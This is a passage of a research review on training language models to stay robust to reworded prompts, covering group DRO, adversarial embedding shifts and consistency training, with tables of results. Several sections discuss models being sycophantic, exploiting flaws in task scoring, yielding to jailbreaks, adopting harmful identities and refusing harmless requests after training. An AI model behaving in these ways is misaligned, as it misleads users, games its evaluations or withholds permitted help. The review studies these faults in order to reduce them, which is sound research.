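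Faulty rewrites may explain part of SDRO's weak results. People scored the rewrites for correct labels, grammar, meaning and fit with the image. The average score was 90.5 per cent for rewrites meant to preserve meaning and 79.5 per cent for the others. One rewrite rule changes "three" to "more than two". If an image shows five bowls, "There are three bowls" is false and "There are more than two bowls" is true, but the rewritten sentence keeps the label "false". The sample-wise rule is likely to select mistakes like this one.

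High accuracy on the reversed sentences can also be misleading. When Gokhale and colleagues hid the video and left only the text, a model trained with the group-wise rule still judged 75 per cent of the reversed VIOLIN sentences correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The model could evidently work out many of the answers from the wording of the rewrites.

All of these test sentences were new, but the 13 transformations were the ones used in training. Gokhale and colleagues also ran six automatic attacks that were not used in training, including swapped characters and replaced words. Average accuracy rose from 74.5 to 75.2 per cent on NLVR2, from 64.3 to 65.7 per cent on VIOLIN and from 78.5 to 85.0 per cent on the yes-or-no questions. Some of the attacks replace words with near-synonyms, much as the training rewrites do. Gokhale and colleagues compared these results only with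 the original models, not with augmentation, so the gains could come from training on any rewrites rather than from choosing the worst ones.

The largest gain on original NLVR2 sentences came at test time, when the program rewrote each sentence and combined the model's answers, with half of the weight on the original sentence and half on the rewrites. This raised accuracy from 79.4 to 82.2 per cent. The same method could be used on a model trained by augmentation, since it requires only a list of transformations, but Gokhale and colleagues did not report that combination.

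### Reasoning problems grouped by difficulty

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* sorts problems by difficulty using the model's own results. Each time the model is given a problem, it makes eight attempts, and the program records whether at least one is correct. The share of recent sets of eight that included a correct attempt determines which of ten groups, from hardest to easiest, the problem belongs to. A problem changes groups as the model gets better at it.

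The adversary keeps a running average of each group's loss, weighted towards recent results, and multiplies the group's training signal by an exponential function of that average. The averaging prevents one noisy batch from dominating. The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on about 14,000 mathematics problems and compared the method with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that scores each response relative to other responses to the same prompt. The model with 4 billion parameters solved 63.7 per cent of benchmark problems in at least one of eight attempts, compared with 56.3 per cent under GRPO. The other two sizes gained 5 to 6 points.

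A smaller experiment on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, measured accuracy on the worst group directly. It was 33.9 per cent with GRPO, 37.7 per cent with a simpler form of group DRO and 39.6 per cent with the smoothed version, so about two thirds of the improvement came from worst-group weighting itself. The groups were probably not the ten levels of difficulty, because the adversary kept about 24 groups active at once. They may have been combinations of the benchmark's subjects and levels.

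The main method is only loosely a worst-case method, even as a way to handle hard problems. It sets the weights using a loss computed from rewards that GRPO has already rescaled within each set of responses, so the loss does not directly measure how often the model fails. For much of training, the heaviest weights went to problems of intermediate difficulty or easier, which the model often solved, rather than to those it almost never solved. This is sensible, because GRPO learns nothing from a problem with no correct attempts, but it makes the method more like a curriculum than a guarantee for the worst group. A second method, which left the weights unchanged and varied the number of training attempts per group, improved the results by about as much.

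The researchers did not test reworded problems or use augmentation as a baseline. The gains show that average-case training can leave language models weaker on some groups of problems, as it does with image classifiers.

*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) starts from the problem of rewording, but its adversary acts on the model's responses. It divides each response into at most eight stretches of text, cutting where the model's next-word prediction was uncertain, and gives more weight to the stretches with the highest loss. On mathematics benchmarks, including tests with a changed prompt format and problems in Spanish, the method scored up to 5.5 points higher than the same training without the adversary. The adversary never produced these changes of wording, so any benefit there must come from better training in general. The paper did not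 compare the method with training on several formats or languages. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, one version raised accuracy from 37.8 to 40.5 per cent, but ordinary supervised fine-tuning also reached 40.5 per cent.

### Optimising the instruction

A developer who cannot retrain a model can still change the instruction that comes before each question. Li's DRO-InstructZero builds on an earlier method, InstructZero. A small open model writes candidate instructions, ChatGPT follows each one on 20 validation examples, and a statistical model uses the scores to select which region of possible instructions to try next. InstructZero looks for the best average score, while DRO-InstructZero looks for the best score after an adversary has shifted weight, within a limit, towards the tasks with the lowest scores.

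On 32 language tasks, with the same number of queries for both methods, mean accuracy rose from 71.9 to 75.6 per cent. Accuracy rose on 18 tasks, stayed the same on 8 and fell on 6. It improved by an average of 11 points on translation from English into three other languages, but fell from 89 to 78 per cent on finding antonyms. Li's summary reports that accuracy on rewriting text in a formal style rose from 61.3 per cent to between 85 and 90 per cent under a shift in the test data, whereas the task-by-task results show a rise from 63 to 68 per cent for formality. The summary's figure is also a range, and the same comparison has no result for most of the alternatives, so the modest average gain across the 32 tasks is safer to rely on.

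The test examples were new, but Li did not report tests on paraphrases of the chosen instruction or the questions. Augmentation in the usual sense does not apply, because the model's parameters stay fixed. The closest equivalent would be to average each candidate instruction's score over several paraphrases of the validation questions, and Li did not include this either.

### Choosing system prompts for differently phrased questions

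Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO*, define their groups by phrasing. They prepared 55 system prompts (standing instructions that a developer places before a user's messages) for each of two subjects, medicine and consumer finance, and asked which would best serve the worst-served phrasings.

Each subject has 60 basic questions, each written in 24 versions. In finance, the versions combine English or Chinese, high or low financial knowledge, high or low assets, and a direct, confused or mistaken way of asking. All 24 versions share a checklist of the information that a good answer should contain. A language model scored the answers on three criteria, which were missing substance, incompleteness and lack of practical detail. Lower scores are better, and the worst case is the highest average score among the 72 combinations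 of version and criterion.

Signs of limited knowledge in a question had the most consistent effect, with answers scoring about 0.1 points worse for missing substance in both subjects. Part of this difference could be legitimate, because someone who knows less may need a simpler answer, but the fixed checklist is meant to mark down even a simple answer if it leaves out important facts.

The method can assign probabilities to several system prompts instead of choosing one. Suppose lower scores are better, and one prompt scores 1 on the first phrasing and 2 on the second, while another does the reverse. Either prompt alone has a worst score of 2, but using each half the time gives both phrasings an expected score of 1.5. Linear programming finds the best probabilities exactly, and Xu and colleagues also require the average score to be at most 0.5 per cent worse than the best single prompt's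 average. They chose the probabilities using 20 of the questions and tested them on the other 40, with five language models.

Compared with having no system prompt, the mixture reduced the worst score by 13.7 per cent on average over the ten combinations of model and subject. Most of this reduction was not due to the worst-case objective, because the single prompt with the best average also reduced the worst score, by 12.2 per cent on average. The mixture had a lower worst score than that prompt in eight of the ten cases, usually by a small amount. The largest difference was for Gemma on finance, where the worst score was 2.04 with the mixture and 2.18 with the single prompt. The mixture also had a lower mean over the worst quarter of the 72 combinations in all ten cases.

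Choosing one prompt by its worst score was no better than choosing by the average. On the test questions, the prompt chosen by worst score had a lower worst score than the one chosen by average in three cases, the same score in three and a higher one in four. With only 20 questions, the worst of 72 averages depends partly on chance, and a prompt can be chosen because it got lucky on a few questions. Chance affects a mixture less, because a mixture pools results from several prompts. The pooling may also explain some of the mixture's advantage on the test questions, since the highest of many averages tends to be lower when each average is less noisy.

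The mixture also protects people only on average. In the two-prompt example, someone who asks a single question still gets an answer that scores 2 half the time. The average matters more when the same person asks many questions, or when the concern is that a whole group of users gets worse answers.

The test questions were new, but they used the same 24 kinds of phrasing as the questions used to select the prompts. Xu and colleagues did not train the models, so they had no augmentation baseline, and choosing prompts by average performance served as the baseline instead. A stricter test would have left one language or one way of asking out of selection and then measured how well the chosen prompts handled it.

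## Experiments with adversarial perturbations and consistency training

A request can be worded in too many ways to list, so researchers often can't compare every wording to find the worst one for training. Some instead use an adversary to search over shifts in the model's internal representation of the prompt, which doesn't require a list of wordings. Others use consistency training, which trains the model to respond to an altered prompt as it does to the original, without searching for the worst case.

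### A reward that separates format from correctness

Tang and colleagues' method, Prompt-Invariant RLVR (PIRL), adds a new reward, an adversary and a consistency penalty to GRPO, which trains the model on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer in the requested format and 0 for anything else, so a correct answer in the wrong place scores the same as a wrong answer.

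Suppose a model gives four responses. One is correct, one is wrong but in the right format, and the program finds no answer in the other two. The usual rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, while PIRL's main reward is 1, 0, −1 and −1. If no response were correct, the usual rewards would all be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt, but with PIRL it would still learn the format.

Tang and colleagues also calculate how much of the variation in the usual reward is due to correctness. Let $p_f$ be the share of responses in the right format and $p_c$ the share with the right answer, and suppose the two are independent. Among responses with the same format outcome, only correctness can change the reward, and this accounts for a share

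$$\frac{1-p_c}{1-p_fp_c}$$

of the total variance. With $p_c=0.6$, the share is 57 per cent when half of the responses have the right format and 93 per cent when 95 per cent do. The usual reward is therefore a poorer guide to correctness while the model still makes many format mistakes.

PIRL's reward also includes a small score from an entailment model, so responses with the same format outcome can still receive different rewards. Tang and colleagues prove that, with this score included, the share of reward variance within format outcomes has a lower bound that does not depend on $p_f$. But with their weight of 0.01, this bound is at most 0.0025 per cent, so the theorem guarantees practically nothing. Training rescales the main reward and the entailment score separately before combining them, which can give the entailment score more influence than its weight suggests.

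### An adversary that shifts the instruction

PIRL then trains the model in repeated rounds:

1. Draw one of five templates at random and put the question into it.
2. Sample four responses and compute their rewards.
3. Shift the instruction's embedding in a direction that makes low-reward responses more likely, and shorten the total shift if it exceeds the limit. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been four shifts.
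4. Sample 16 responses to the shifted prompt, and update the model to make the better ones more likely.
5. In the same update, penalise differences between the model's next-token probabilities under the shifted and the unshifted prompt.

The adversary cannot differentiate the reward program, so it estimates the direction in step 3 from the sampled responses:

$$\hat g=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\big(\bar R_{-i}-R_i\big)\,\nabla_\delta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,\delta).$$

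Here $\delta$ is the shift, $G$ is 4, $R_i$ is the reward of response $y_i$, and $\bar R_{-i}$ is the average reward of the other three. If the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and −1, the factors in brackets are −1, −1, 0.33 and 1.67. The shift therefore moves mainly towards making the unreadable response more likely and the two correct ones less likely. An estimate from four responses is noisy, which is another reason the adversary may miss the worst shift within the limit. PIRL uses each shift for four model updates to save computation, and training takes about 25 per cent longer than with ordinary GRPO.

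The penalty in step 5 is the average KL divergence per token between the two sets of probabilities. The probabilities under the unshifted prompt are a fixed target, so the penalty pulls the model's behaviour under the shifted prompt towards its normal behaviour. A model can give the same wrong answer to both prompts, so PIRL relies on the reward to favour right answers.

### Results with unfamiliar templates

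Tang and colleagues trained two models that take images and text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, on exam, medical and document questions. They compared PIRL with ordinary GRPO on a single template and with augmentation (GRPO on the same five templates as PIRL). The stress test replaced the training template with one from a set of up to 15, so at least ten templates in the full set were new to every model. The table gives the resulting change in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy, in percentage points.

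| Benchmark | Untrained | Ordinary GRPO | Augmentation | PIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMK12 (mathematics and science) | +1.0 | −0.8 | −0.9 | +0.4 |
| MathVista (mathematics) | +1.2 | −4.4 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| OlympiadBench (physics) | −1.3 | −1.6 | −0.2 | +1.1 |
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | +1.6 | −2.3 | −1.3 | +0.8 |
| PathVQA (pathology) | −0.6 | −6.7 | −2.6 | −0.8 |
| GMAI-MMBench (medicine) | −2.4 | −2.4 | −1.3 | −2.7 |
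| DocVQA (documents) | +0.4 | −2.4 | −0.9 | +0.2 |
| Mean | 0.0 | −2.9 | −1.1 | −0.1 |

The untrained model's score did not drop on average, so most of the sensitivity to templates came from reinforcement learning. PIRL largely prevented this sensitivity. The pattern was weaker for Qwen3-VL-8B, where the mean drop was 1.3 points with ordinary GRPO, 0.9 with augmentation and 0.5 with PIRL.

GMAI-MMBench is an exception. For both models, augmentation lost 1.3 points and PIRL lost 2.7. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, PIRL was still more accurate in the stress test, at 42.1 per cent compared with 40.9, because it started higher. With Qwen3-VL-8B, it was less accurate, at 43.6 per cent compared with 44.9. A smaller loss therefore does not always mean higher accuracy in the stress test. Averaged across all seven benchmarks, PIRL's stress-test accuracy was about 2 points higher than augmentation's for each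 model.

PIRL lost less than augmentation in 11 of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark. But Tang and colleagues regard differences of up to about 1.5 points as inconclusive, and only four of the 11 differences are larger, all on VQA-RAD and PathVQA.

The training also improved robustness only for the kind of input that the adversary shifted. Training with shifted instructions made the model more robust to rewording but not to altered images. Robustness to altered images required an adversary that acted on images.

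### When the test changes the question

A second test altered the questions as well as the templates. A program paraphrased questions, added irrelevant sentences, shuffled or added answer options, switched between multiple-choice and open questions, and cropped or recoloured images. On MathVista, accuracy fell by 47.0 to 49.0 points for both models, whether they were untrained or trained in any of the three ways.

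Tang and colleagues explain that this test turned MathVista's multiple-choice questions into open ones, which is more than a paraphrase. Unlike an open question, a multiple-choice question includes the right answer among its options, so a model can rule some out, and a blind guess among four is right a quarter of the time. The correct answer may be the same, but the best achievable score is probably lower for the open version, so the two versions do not form a semantic equivalence class of the kind the worst-case objective assumes. The untrained models also lost 47 points, so no training method caused the drop.

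Changes to document layout lowered every model's DocVQA score by 20 to 23 points. On VQA-RAD, PIRL lost fewer points than augmentation with both models (7.3 and 7.6, compared with 9.1 and 9.2), but on MMK12 it lost slightly more with both.

### Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing

Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing, the method introduced in *Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025), also perturbs a model's internal representations, but it limits the perturbation's effect on the loss instead of its length. The method was motivated by a test of Llama-2-13b-chat on RobustAlpacaEval, a set of 100 queries with ten paraphrases each. Response quality tended to fall more when the worst paraphrase was farther from the original query in the model's internal representation. The rank correlation was 0.36, which is too weak to identify bad paraphrases by distance alone.

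The method has two loops. For a query with a known good answer, let $J_0$ be the model's loss on that answer, and let $J_\delta$ be the loss after adding a vector $\delta$ to the activations at one layer. The inner loop keeps the model fixed and looks for the longest vector that hardly changes the loss:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad |J_\delta-J_0|\le\varepsilon.$$

Fu and Barez reason that a paraphrase can move the internal representation a long way without making the right answer much less likely. To keep the perturbation $\delta$ from raising the loss by more than $\varepsilon$, they subtract a penalty for exceeding that limit. After each change to $\delta$, they increase the penalty if the increase in loss exceeds the limit and reduce it otherwise. The outer loop then fixes $\delta$ and updates the model to reduce $J_\delta$. The model also trains on unperturbed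 examples.

Fu and Barez maximise the length of $\delta$ under a limit on the loss, whereas latent adversarial training, an earlier method, maximises the loss under a limit on the length. If the inner loop respects its limit, $\delta$ raises the loss by at most $\varepsilon$, and they examined values of $\varepsilon$ between 0.01 and 0.10. The limit excludes paraphrases that raise the loss a lot, which matter most for robustness, so the method does not search for the wording that the model handles worst, as the worst-case objective does. It may still make a model less sensitive to rewording in general.

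Fu and Barez fine-tuned three models and had GPT-4o-mini compare their responses with GPT-4's. They measured the worst win rate, which is the chance of beating GPT-4 on each query's worst paraphrase, averaged over queries. Their method raised this rate for all three models, but only to between 1.6 and 4.0 per cent. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning benchmarks hardly changed.

These gains are hard to distinguish from noise. Fu and Barez report a worst win rate of 2.0 per cent for the full method on Llama-3-8B in the main comparison, but 5.0 per cent in a separate experiment that tested the parts of the method. This 3-point gap is larger than most of the differences between methods. In the separate experiment, removing the limit on the loss reduced the worst win rate to 1.6 per cent, and removing the ordinary examples reduced it to 0.3 per cent. Further training on human-style preferences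 widened the method's lead over ordinary fine-tuning to 7 points in the average win rate, but its lead in the worst win rate was only 0.3 points.

### Consistency in outputs or in activations

Consistency training has been most successful against sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user who is wrong. Adding "I like answer A, but what do you think?" to a multiple-choice question doesn't change the correct answer, so the prompts with and without this cue belong to the same semantic equivalence class. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training a model to ignore such cues.

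The output-level version, from earlier work by Chua and colleagues, fine-tunes the model to give the same response when the cue is present as it gave without the cue. This is data augmentation with the model's own responses as labels, so it involves no adversary.

The activation-level version acts before the model has written anything. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(x_{\mathrm{cue}})-h_{0,t,l}(x_{\mathrm{clean}})\big\|^2,$$

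where $h_{\theta,t,l}$ is the activation of the trained model at token $t$ and layer $l$, and $h_0$ is that of the original model. The average covers all layers but only the text at the end that both prompts share, because training on every position was unstable.

Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea by copying activations from the clean prompt into the run with the cue. This raised the rate at which the small model Gemma 2 2B avoided the user's wrong suggestion from 49 to 86 per cent. Activation-level training raised it to only 64 per cent. The intervention covered every position in the prompt, while the training covered only the shared ending, which may explain part of the difference.

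Across five models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two versions reduced sycophancy about equally. The test questions came from a different benchmark than the training questions, but the cue was of the same kind. Neither version harmed general knowledge much, and output-level training slightly improved it in the two largest Gemma models. Despite their similar results, the two versions changed the model differently inside. In Gemma 3 4B, output-level training made the responses to the two prompts more alike but the activations less alike.

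The two versions differed more on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. Output-level training prevented more jailbreaks than activation-level training, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests, while activation-level training had little effect on them. Irpan and colleagues warn that models might learn to ignore too much of a prompt, and that their tests may not have detected this.

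### On-policy training and other parts of the network

In output-level training, the model learns from responses that it wrote before training began. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that this leads it to memorise the surface form of the examples. In their version, the model responds afresh to the altered prompt at every step. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees the clean prompt, then scores each token $y_t$ of that response:

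$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},x_{\mathrm{cue}})-\log\pi_0(y_t\mid y_{<t},x_{\mathrm{clean}}).$$

If a user insists that the answer is C, the trained model might give C a probability of 0.6, while the frozen copy gives it only 0.1. Then $\delta_t=\ln 6\approx1.8$, and training makes C less likely. This corrects mistakes the model currently makes, which a fixed set of good responses may never contain.

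Averaged over three models, the rate of adopting the user's wrong answer was 15.4 per cent before training, 11.2 per cent after training on fixed responses and 8.1 per cent after on-policy training. Sycophancy training on fixed responses also lowered the scores of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, by 15 to 35 points on three general benchmarks, whereas after on-policy training the model stayed within about 7 points of its original scores. On-policy training needs more computation because the model must write new responses throughout training.

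The sycophancy test again used new questions with familiar cues. A harder test of transfer used safety facts, such as the danger of giving a toddler whole cherry tomatoes. Only the frozen copy had the relevant fact in its prompt, so the trained model had to learn to mention such facts without being given them. The test facts came from different areas of safety than the training facts. On-policy training did better than training on fixed responses for two of three models and equally well for the third. But with Llama 3.1 8B it also caused some unnecessary refusals, and the score on harmless questions fell from 0.89 to 0.81.

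Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, applied the activation-level idea to two other parts of the network. One version matches the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The other matches activations inside the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. Averaged over five models, the attention version scored 0.019 on a held-out measure of sycophancy (lower is better), and the feed-forward version scored 0.19. Both did much better than output-level training.

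The ranking reversed in other tests. When a user repeatedly rejects its answers, Gemma 3 27B starts to write as if distressed. Output-level training almost eliminated this, while all three internal versions made it more frequent than in the untrained model.

Some of these experiments tested the model on cues absent from training. In one, biographical facts in the prompt led the model to adopt the identity of the person they described. Gautam and colleagues trained the model only with facts about Hitler and tested it on 44 people and characters, 43 of them new. Output-level and feed-forward training both stopped the model from adopting any of these identities, but feed-forward training made its answers worse when the person was harmless.

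Another experiment used models that misbehaved mainly under a particular system prompt. Output-level training with that prompt reduced the misbehaviour to almost zero in three models, and also reduced it under paraphrases of the prompt. So consistency training can transfer to unseen wordings, at least when they express the same cue.

### When consistency makes a model more sycophantic

Consistency training copies whatever the model does on the clean prompt, including its faults. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned open models to have specific faults and then applied seven consistency methods. To produce sycophancy, they trained models to confirm users' correct answers to arithmetic problems, and the models then confirmed incorrect answers too. The table gives the mean percentage-point change in each fault's frequency for the two methods that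 Irpan and colleagues compared.

| Fault | Activation-level | Output-level |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Broad misbehaviour learned from narrow bad examples | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Relying on a misleading feature of the text | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Sycophancy rose by 10.0 points under output-level training, but the increase is not statistically significant, since sycophancy fell in 7 of the 20 runs. Under activation-level training, it fell in only 2 of 20 runs. Across all seven methods, it fell in a quarter of the 174 runs.

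These results are compatible with those of Irpan and colleagues, whose models usually behaved well when the prompt contained no cue. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, so the responses they learned to copy were often sycophantic too. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in Llama models without instruction tuning, while the average change in the instruction-tuned versions was −0.2. The risk therefore seems greatest when developers apply consistency training before instruction tuning.

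Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy persists because it is a stable behaviour. Sycophantic responses followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while attempts to exploit the scoring varied widely. They also prove that choosing the highest-scoring of several responses makes a fault more common if higher-scoring responses are more likely to contain it. For example, if 40 per cent of responses are sycophantic and always outscore the rest, the highest-scoring of three is sycophantic 78 per cent of the time ($1-0.6^3$).

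But in their measurements, a response's score was a weak predictor of whether it contained a fault. They conclude that most of the effects come from the kind of text the model trains on, not from the selection. The evidence for sycophancy is mixed. Training on a single unselected response per prompt lowered it by only 0.7 points, whereas training on responses the model had reviewed and rewritten raised it by 7.8 points. The cause of the increase is therefore still unclear.

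Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should optimise language models for consistency, and they acknowledge the finding of Africa and Mani. In their formulation, consistency is an addition to an ordinary objective:

$$\max_\theta\ \Big[\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]\Big].$$

The term $\mathcal{L}$ measures performance against correct answers or external rewards, and $\phi$ is 0 when a pair of responses is consistent and −1 when it is inconsistent. Pres and colleagues include both terms to prevent trivial solutions, such as a model that always gives the same answer.

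If $\lambda$ is too large, a model that is always wrong can score higher than one that is usually right. Suppose one model answers a question correctly in nine of ten wordings, and another gives the same wrong answer in all ten. If $\mathcal{L}$ is accuracy and we draw two wordings independently, the first model is inconsistent 18 per cent of the time. It scores $0.9-0.18\lambda$, which falls below the second model's score of 0 once $\lambda$ exceeds 5.

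With a moderate $\lambda$, the extra term works well against entrenched faults, but it requires correct answers or reliable rewards, and much of the appeal of consistency training is that it can do without them. For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues use a less demanding safeguard. They train only on prompts where the model already behaves well, though someone still has to define what counts as behaving well. PIRL uses both terms, a consistency penalty and a reward for correct answers.

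### How much the search adds to augmentation

Comparing adversarial training with ordinary training alone cannot show that the adversary helps, because a model might gain as much from seeing a few more wordings. Tang and colleagues tested the parts of PIRL separately on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, measuring average performance on the three exam benchmarks. This experiment had no run with five templates alone, so the second row below averages the matching results from their main comparison.

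| Training | Accuracy in the stress test | Change from the training template |
|---|---|---|
| One template, usual reward | 41.9% | −2.3 |
| Five templates, usual reward | 43.6% | −0.6 |
| One template, new reward, adversary | 43.4% | −0.9 |
| Five templates, new reward | 44.4% | 0.0 |
| Five templates, new reward, adversary | 45.1% | +0.6 |

Five templates account for most of the improvement. Adding the adversary to the templates and the new reward improves the change by 0.6 points, well below the 1.5 points that Tang and colleagues require for a conclusive difference. They accept that the experiment does not show that either the new reward or the adversary is necessary. The adversary may be more useful to a developer who has only one template, but the experiment cannot separate its effect from the new reward's there either.

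Fu and Barez also compared the worst win rates from their method with those from augmentation, which added one paraphrase for each of 10,000 queries.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Augmentation | Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.44% | 1.77% | 1.99% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.01% | 1.64% | 1.59% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.04% | 2.50% | 4.01% |

The differences between the last two columns are tiny. With 100 queries, a single query can change the win rate by one point. Fu and Barez tested Llama-2-13B on only 40 queries, where a single query can change it by 2.5 points, so even the 1.5-point gap is smaller than the effect of one query. Their method had a clearer advantage in the average win rate, where it beat augmentation by 0.7 to 1.7 points. This gain is useful, but a worst-case method is meant to improve the worst-case win rate.

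Training with a consistency penalty on the same paraphrases gave Llama-3-8B the highest worst-case win rate in the comparison, 3.09 per cent, but its average win rate fell to 11.6 per cent, from 15.4 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning. The model may have become more consistent partly by giving worse responses to the wordings it had handled well.

In these two studies, searching the space of internal representations adds little measurable benefit once training includes several wordings. This could be because the adversaries were weak. PIRL's takes four noisy steps within a small ball, and Fu and Barez's avoids perturbations that raise the loss much. A better experiment would keep the templates and reward the same and replace the adversary's shift with a random one of equal length. It would also give augmentation the extra 25 per cent of training time that PIRL's adversary uses, which could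 be spent on more templates.

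## Tests of trained models on reworded prompts

Anyone who can run a trained model can test it on reworded prompts, whatever the training method. Some researchers report clear drops in accuracy on such tests, and others report almost none. Much of the disagreement comes from how they scored the answers and whether they looked at averages or at individual questions.

### Hard phrasings differ from model to model

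In 2024, Cao and colleagues made an early measurement with RobustAlpacaEval, the set of 100 requests with ten paraphrases each. GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases, and people reviewed and corrected them. The measure is again the win rate, this time against GPT-4 Turbo, which also judged the responses. The worst score below is the lowest win rate among a request's eleven wordings (the original and ten paraphrases), averaged over all requests. The best score is the highest win rate, averaged the same way.

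| Model | Original wording | Worst wording | Best wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-2B | 16.3% | 4.4% | 36.6% | 15.3% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 17.5% | 5.4% | 39.9% | 20.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 25.6% | 5.4% | 43.5% | 19.5% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 29.6% | 8.7% | 62.4% | 31.0% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 32.2% | 9.4% | 54.9% | 29.2% |

Llama-2-70B-chat's win rate was 9.38 per cent with the worst wording of each request and 54.86 per cent with the best. The models tested are now old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. Different models had trouble with different wordings, which is a more lasting result.

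The two Gemma models had the same worst wording on 13 per cent of requests, the three Llama models on 2 per cent, and all seven models on almost none. If each model's worst wording were random among the eleven, two models would agree on 9 per cent of requests and three on 0.8 per cent, so the overlap was only slightly above chance. Cao and colleagues also compared how the models ranked all eleven wordings, using Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that is 1 when all the rankings are identical. W was 0.238 for the seven models, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.11 between pairs of models. For the Gemma pair it was 0.548, close to the average of 0.5 for two random rankings, and the correlation between the two models was about 0.10.

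A fixed list of hard phrasings is therefore a poor substitute for a search on the model being trained. If a developer trained Gemma 7B on Gemma 2B's worst wording of every request, the list would include Gemma 7B's own worst wording for 13 requests in 100, compared with 9 for a random list. The training would differ little from augmentation with one random paraphrase per request. Cao and colleagues could not reliably predict the worst wording from a model's internal states or from the probability it assigned to the prompt. The search also has to be repeated as the model changes, but it is unclear how often, because they compared separate models, and the worst wordings may change more slowly during a single training run.

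### Reworded benchmark and clinical questions

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each of nearly 53,000 questions. As the wording changed, models gave more than one answer to 15 to 30 per cent of questions on average, depending on the benchmark. On MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, 28 models did better with the original wording than with typical random mixtures of wordings, five did about equally well and one did worse. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation above 0.9 on every benchmark.

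A model that understands paraphrases well can still score lower on them than on the original wording if the benchmark was in its training data. It may have memorised the answers to the exact questions, which would make the original score too high. Lunardi and colleagues found that the original wording tended to give more models an advantage on older benchmarks, as one would expect from memorisation, but with only six benchmarks the trend was not statistically significant. They had also not yet checked the paraphrases by hand.

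Their results show that consistency can be a misleading measure of quality. Six models had nearly identical scores, between 22 and 27 per cent on every benchmark, which suggests that they chose the same option number every time. Accuracy and consistency had a correlation of 0.79 among models with more than 15 billion parameters, but −0.51 among smaller models.

*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) reports a smaller test, in which Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B answered about 600 school science questions and each model also answered paraphrases written by the other. Accuracy was 6 to 10 percentage points lower on the paraphrases. Some rewordings turned a wrong answer into a right one, but more turned a right answer into a wrong one. Navarro Carranza acknowledges that some paraphrases added or omitted information and that the strict answer format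 seems to have caused some errors, so the effect of wording alone is probably smaller.

Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, used more carefully vetted rewrites, which had passed automatic checks and a clinician's review. They tested 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 200 medical questions and 1,761 rewrites. Depending on the model and dataset, the answer changed on 7 to 17 per cent of rewrites. On 15 to 37 per cent of questions, the model answered at least one wording correctly and another incorrectly.

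These changes were concentrated in some questions. In one dataset, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer on 7 per cent of the rewrites, and correctness changed on 20 per cent of the questions. If the answer changes had been spread evenly and independently, they would have affected nearly half of the questions. Part of this gap may come from switches between wrong answers, which don't change correctness. Asking the question in a different form and replacing clinical terms with everyday ones were among the most disruptive rewrites, while expanding abbreviations usually did less harm. Medical training did not consistently make models more robust.

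Alkaeed and colleagues ran the main tests on models compressed to 4 bits per parameter, and repeated them at 16 bits for eight models on both datasets. Compression increased the share of questions for which the correctness of the answer depended on wording in 13 of the 16 comparisons. For Llama 3.1 8B on one dataset, the share rose from 12 to 20 per cent. Testing the full model may therefore overstate the robustness of a compressed version that a hospital runs.

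### Smaller changes in newer models

Two tests from 2026 found smaller changes in newer models, although both were side checks in studies of other questions. For their October 2026 study of simple emergencies, Li and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrite each of the 285 prompts in which the object is in greater danger. Two other models checked the rewrites and accepted 262. Four models then answered each accepted rewrite four times. The share of responses that put the person or animal first changed as follows.

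| Model | Original prompts | Reworded prompts | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −3.0 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | +2.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −1.1 |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −5.6 |

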